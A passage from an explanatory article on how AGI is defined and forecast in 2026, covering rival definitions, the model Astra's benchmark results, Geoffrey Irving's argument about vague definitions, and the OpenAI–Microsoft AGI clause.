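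It is fair to ask whether the sceptics are consistent. Marcus also co-wrote the 2025 definition based on ten abilities. Forrester thinks that several tasks on Marcus's other list describe superintelligence rather than AGI, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. Others think AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already general, because they could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), relays Agüera y Arcas's distinction between generality and level of skill, by which a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, who helped to found the AGI field, disagrees, and expects a truly intelligent system to learn better than people do from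 far less reading.

| Standard for AGI | Has AI met it? |
|---|---|
| Can do things it was not directly trained to do (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, by 2023, in their view |
| Can build a business worth $1 billion (Fridman) | Yes, according to Huang in March 2026 |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Nobody has named a test |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and the project had not scored a newer model by August 2026 |
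| Can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | ARC Prize does not claim so for Astra |

ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, although Astra had nearly completed its hardest benchmark in one of two set-ups. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the stricter set-up, where Astra did much worse.

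Astra's other results, as AGI Society lists them, are uneven. It scored 97.6 percent on very hard mathematics, 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Within days of the launch, OpenAI also presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof and Astra had turned it into a form that a computer could check, so the discovery is evidence of the company's capability rather than Astra's.

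Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agreed but suggested the term still matters to a company that has to raise money.

### Vague definitions from far away and up close

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a vague definition of AGI does little harm while AGI is far away but more as it gets closer. Similarly, whether "arriving" in a city means reaching the suburbs or the central station hardly matters to a driver a thousand kilometres away, but matters a great deal to one already in the suburbs.

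Cotra's forecast fits this argument. Her 10 percent date and her almost-80 percent date were 69 years apart, so two definitions that machines would meet five years apart could have had the same forecast without anyone noticing. Simon's prediction also fits, since he was wrong under any reasonable reading of "work".

In 2026, informed people date AGI anywhere from 2023 to some time in the future, and the corrected version of Davidson's model gives 2030. The disagreement over what counts as AGI now spans about as many years as the remaining wait. More evidence about Astra would not settle it, because Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

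In the survey by Grace and her co-authors, a change of wording moved the forecast date by 69 years, even though the event was still decades off. Both questions were fairly clear, but the researchers surveyed answered them inconsistently, which is a problem with surveys that a sharper definition would not fix. Still, the result shows that forecasters cannot ignore wording just because an event is distant.

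Irving's argument also depends on machines meeting the rival definitions in quick succession. Fast progress makes that more likely. If one definition requires ten times as much effective compute as another, the gap between them is 1.8 years at Cotra's growth rate and about one year at the measured rate. But if progress is uneven, a definition that includes manual work could take decades longer to satisfy than one limited to work at a computer, and a gap that long would matter even in a forecast of a distant date. A forecaster can use a loose definition for a distant date only after checking that the abilities it leaves ambiguous are likely to arrive together.

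OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft is the clearest case of a vague definition causing practical problems. Under the agreement, the two companies' rights would change when AGI arrived, although, as Siegler observes, they had never managed to agree on what AGI was. By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, the contract no longer included this trigger, so its terms did not depend on whether he was right.
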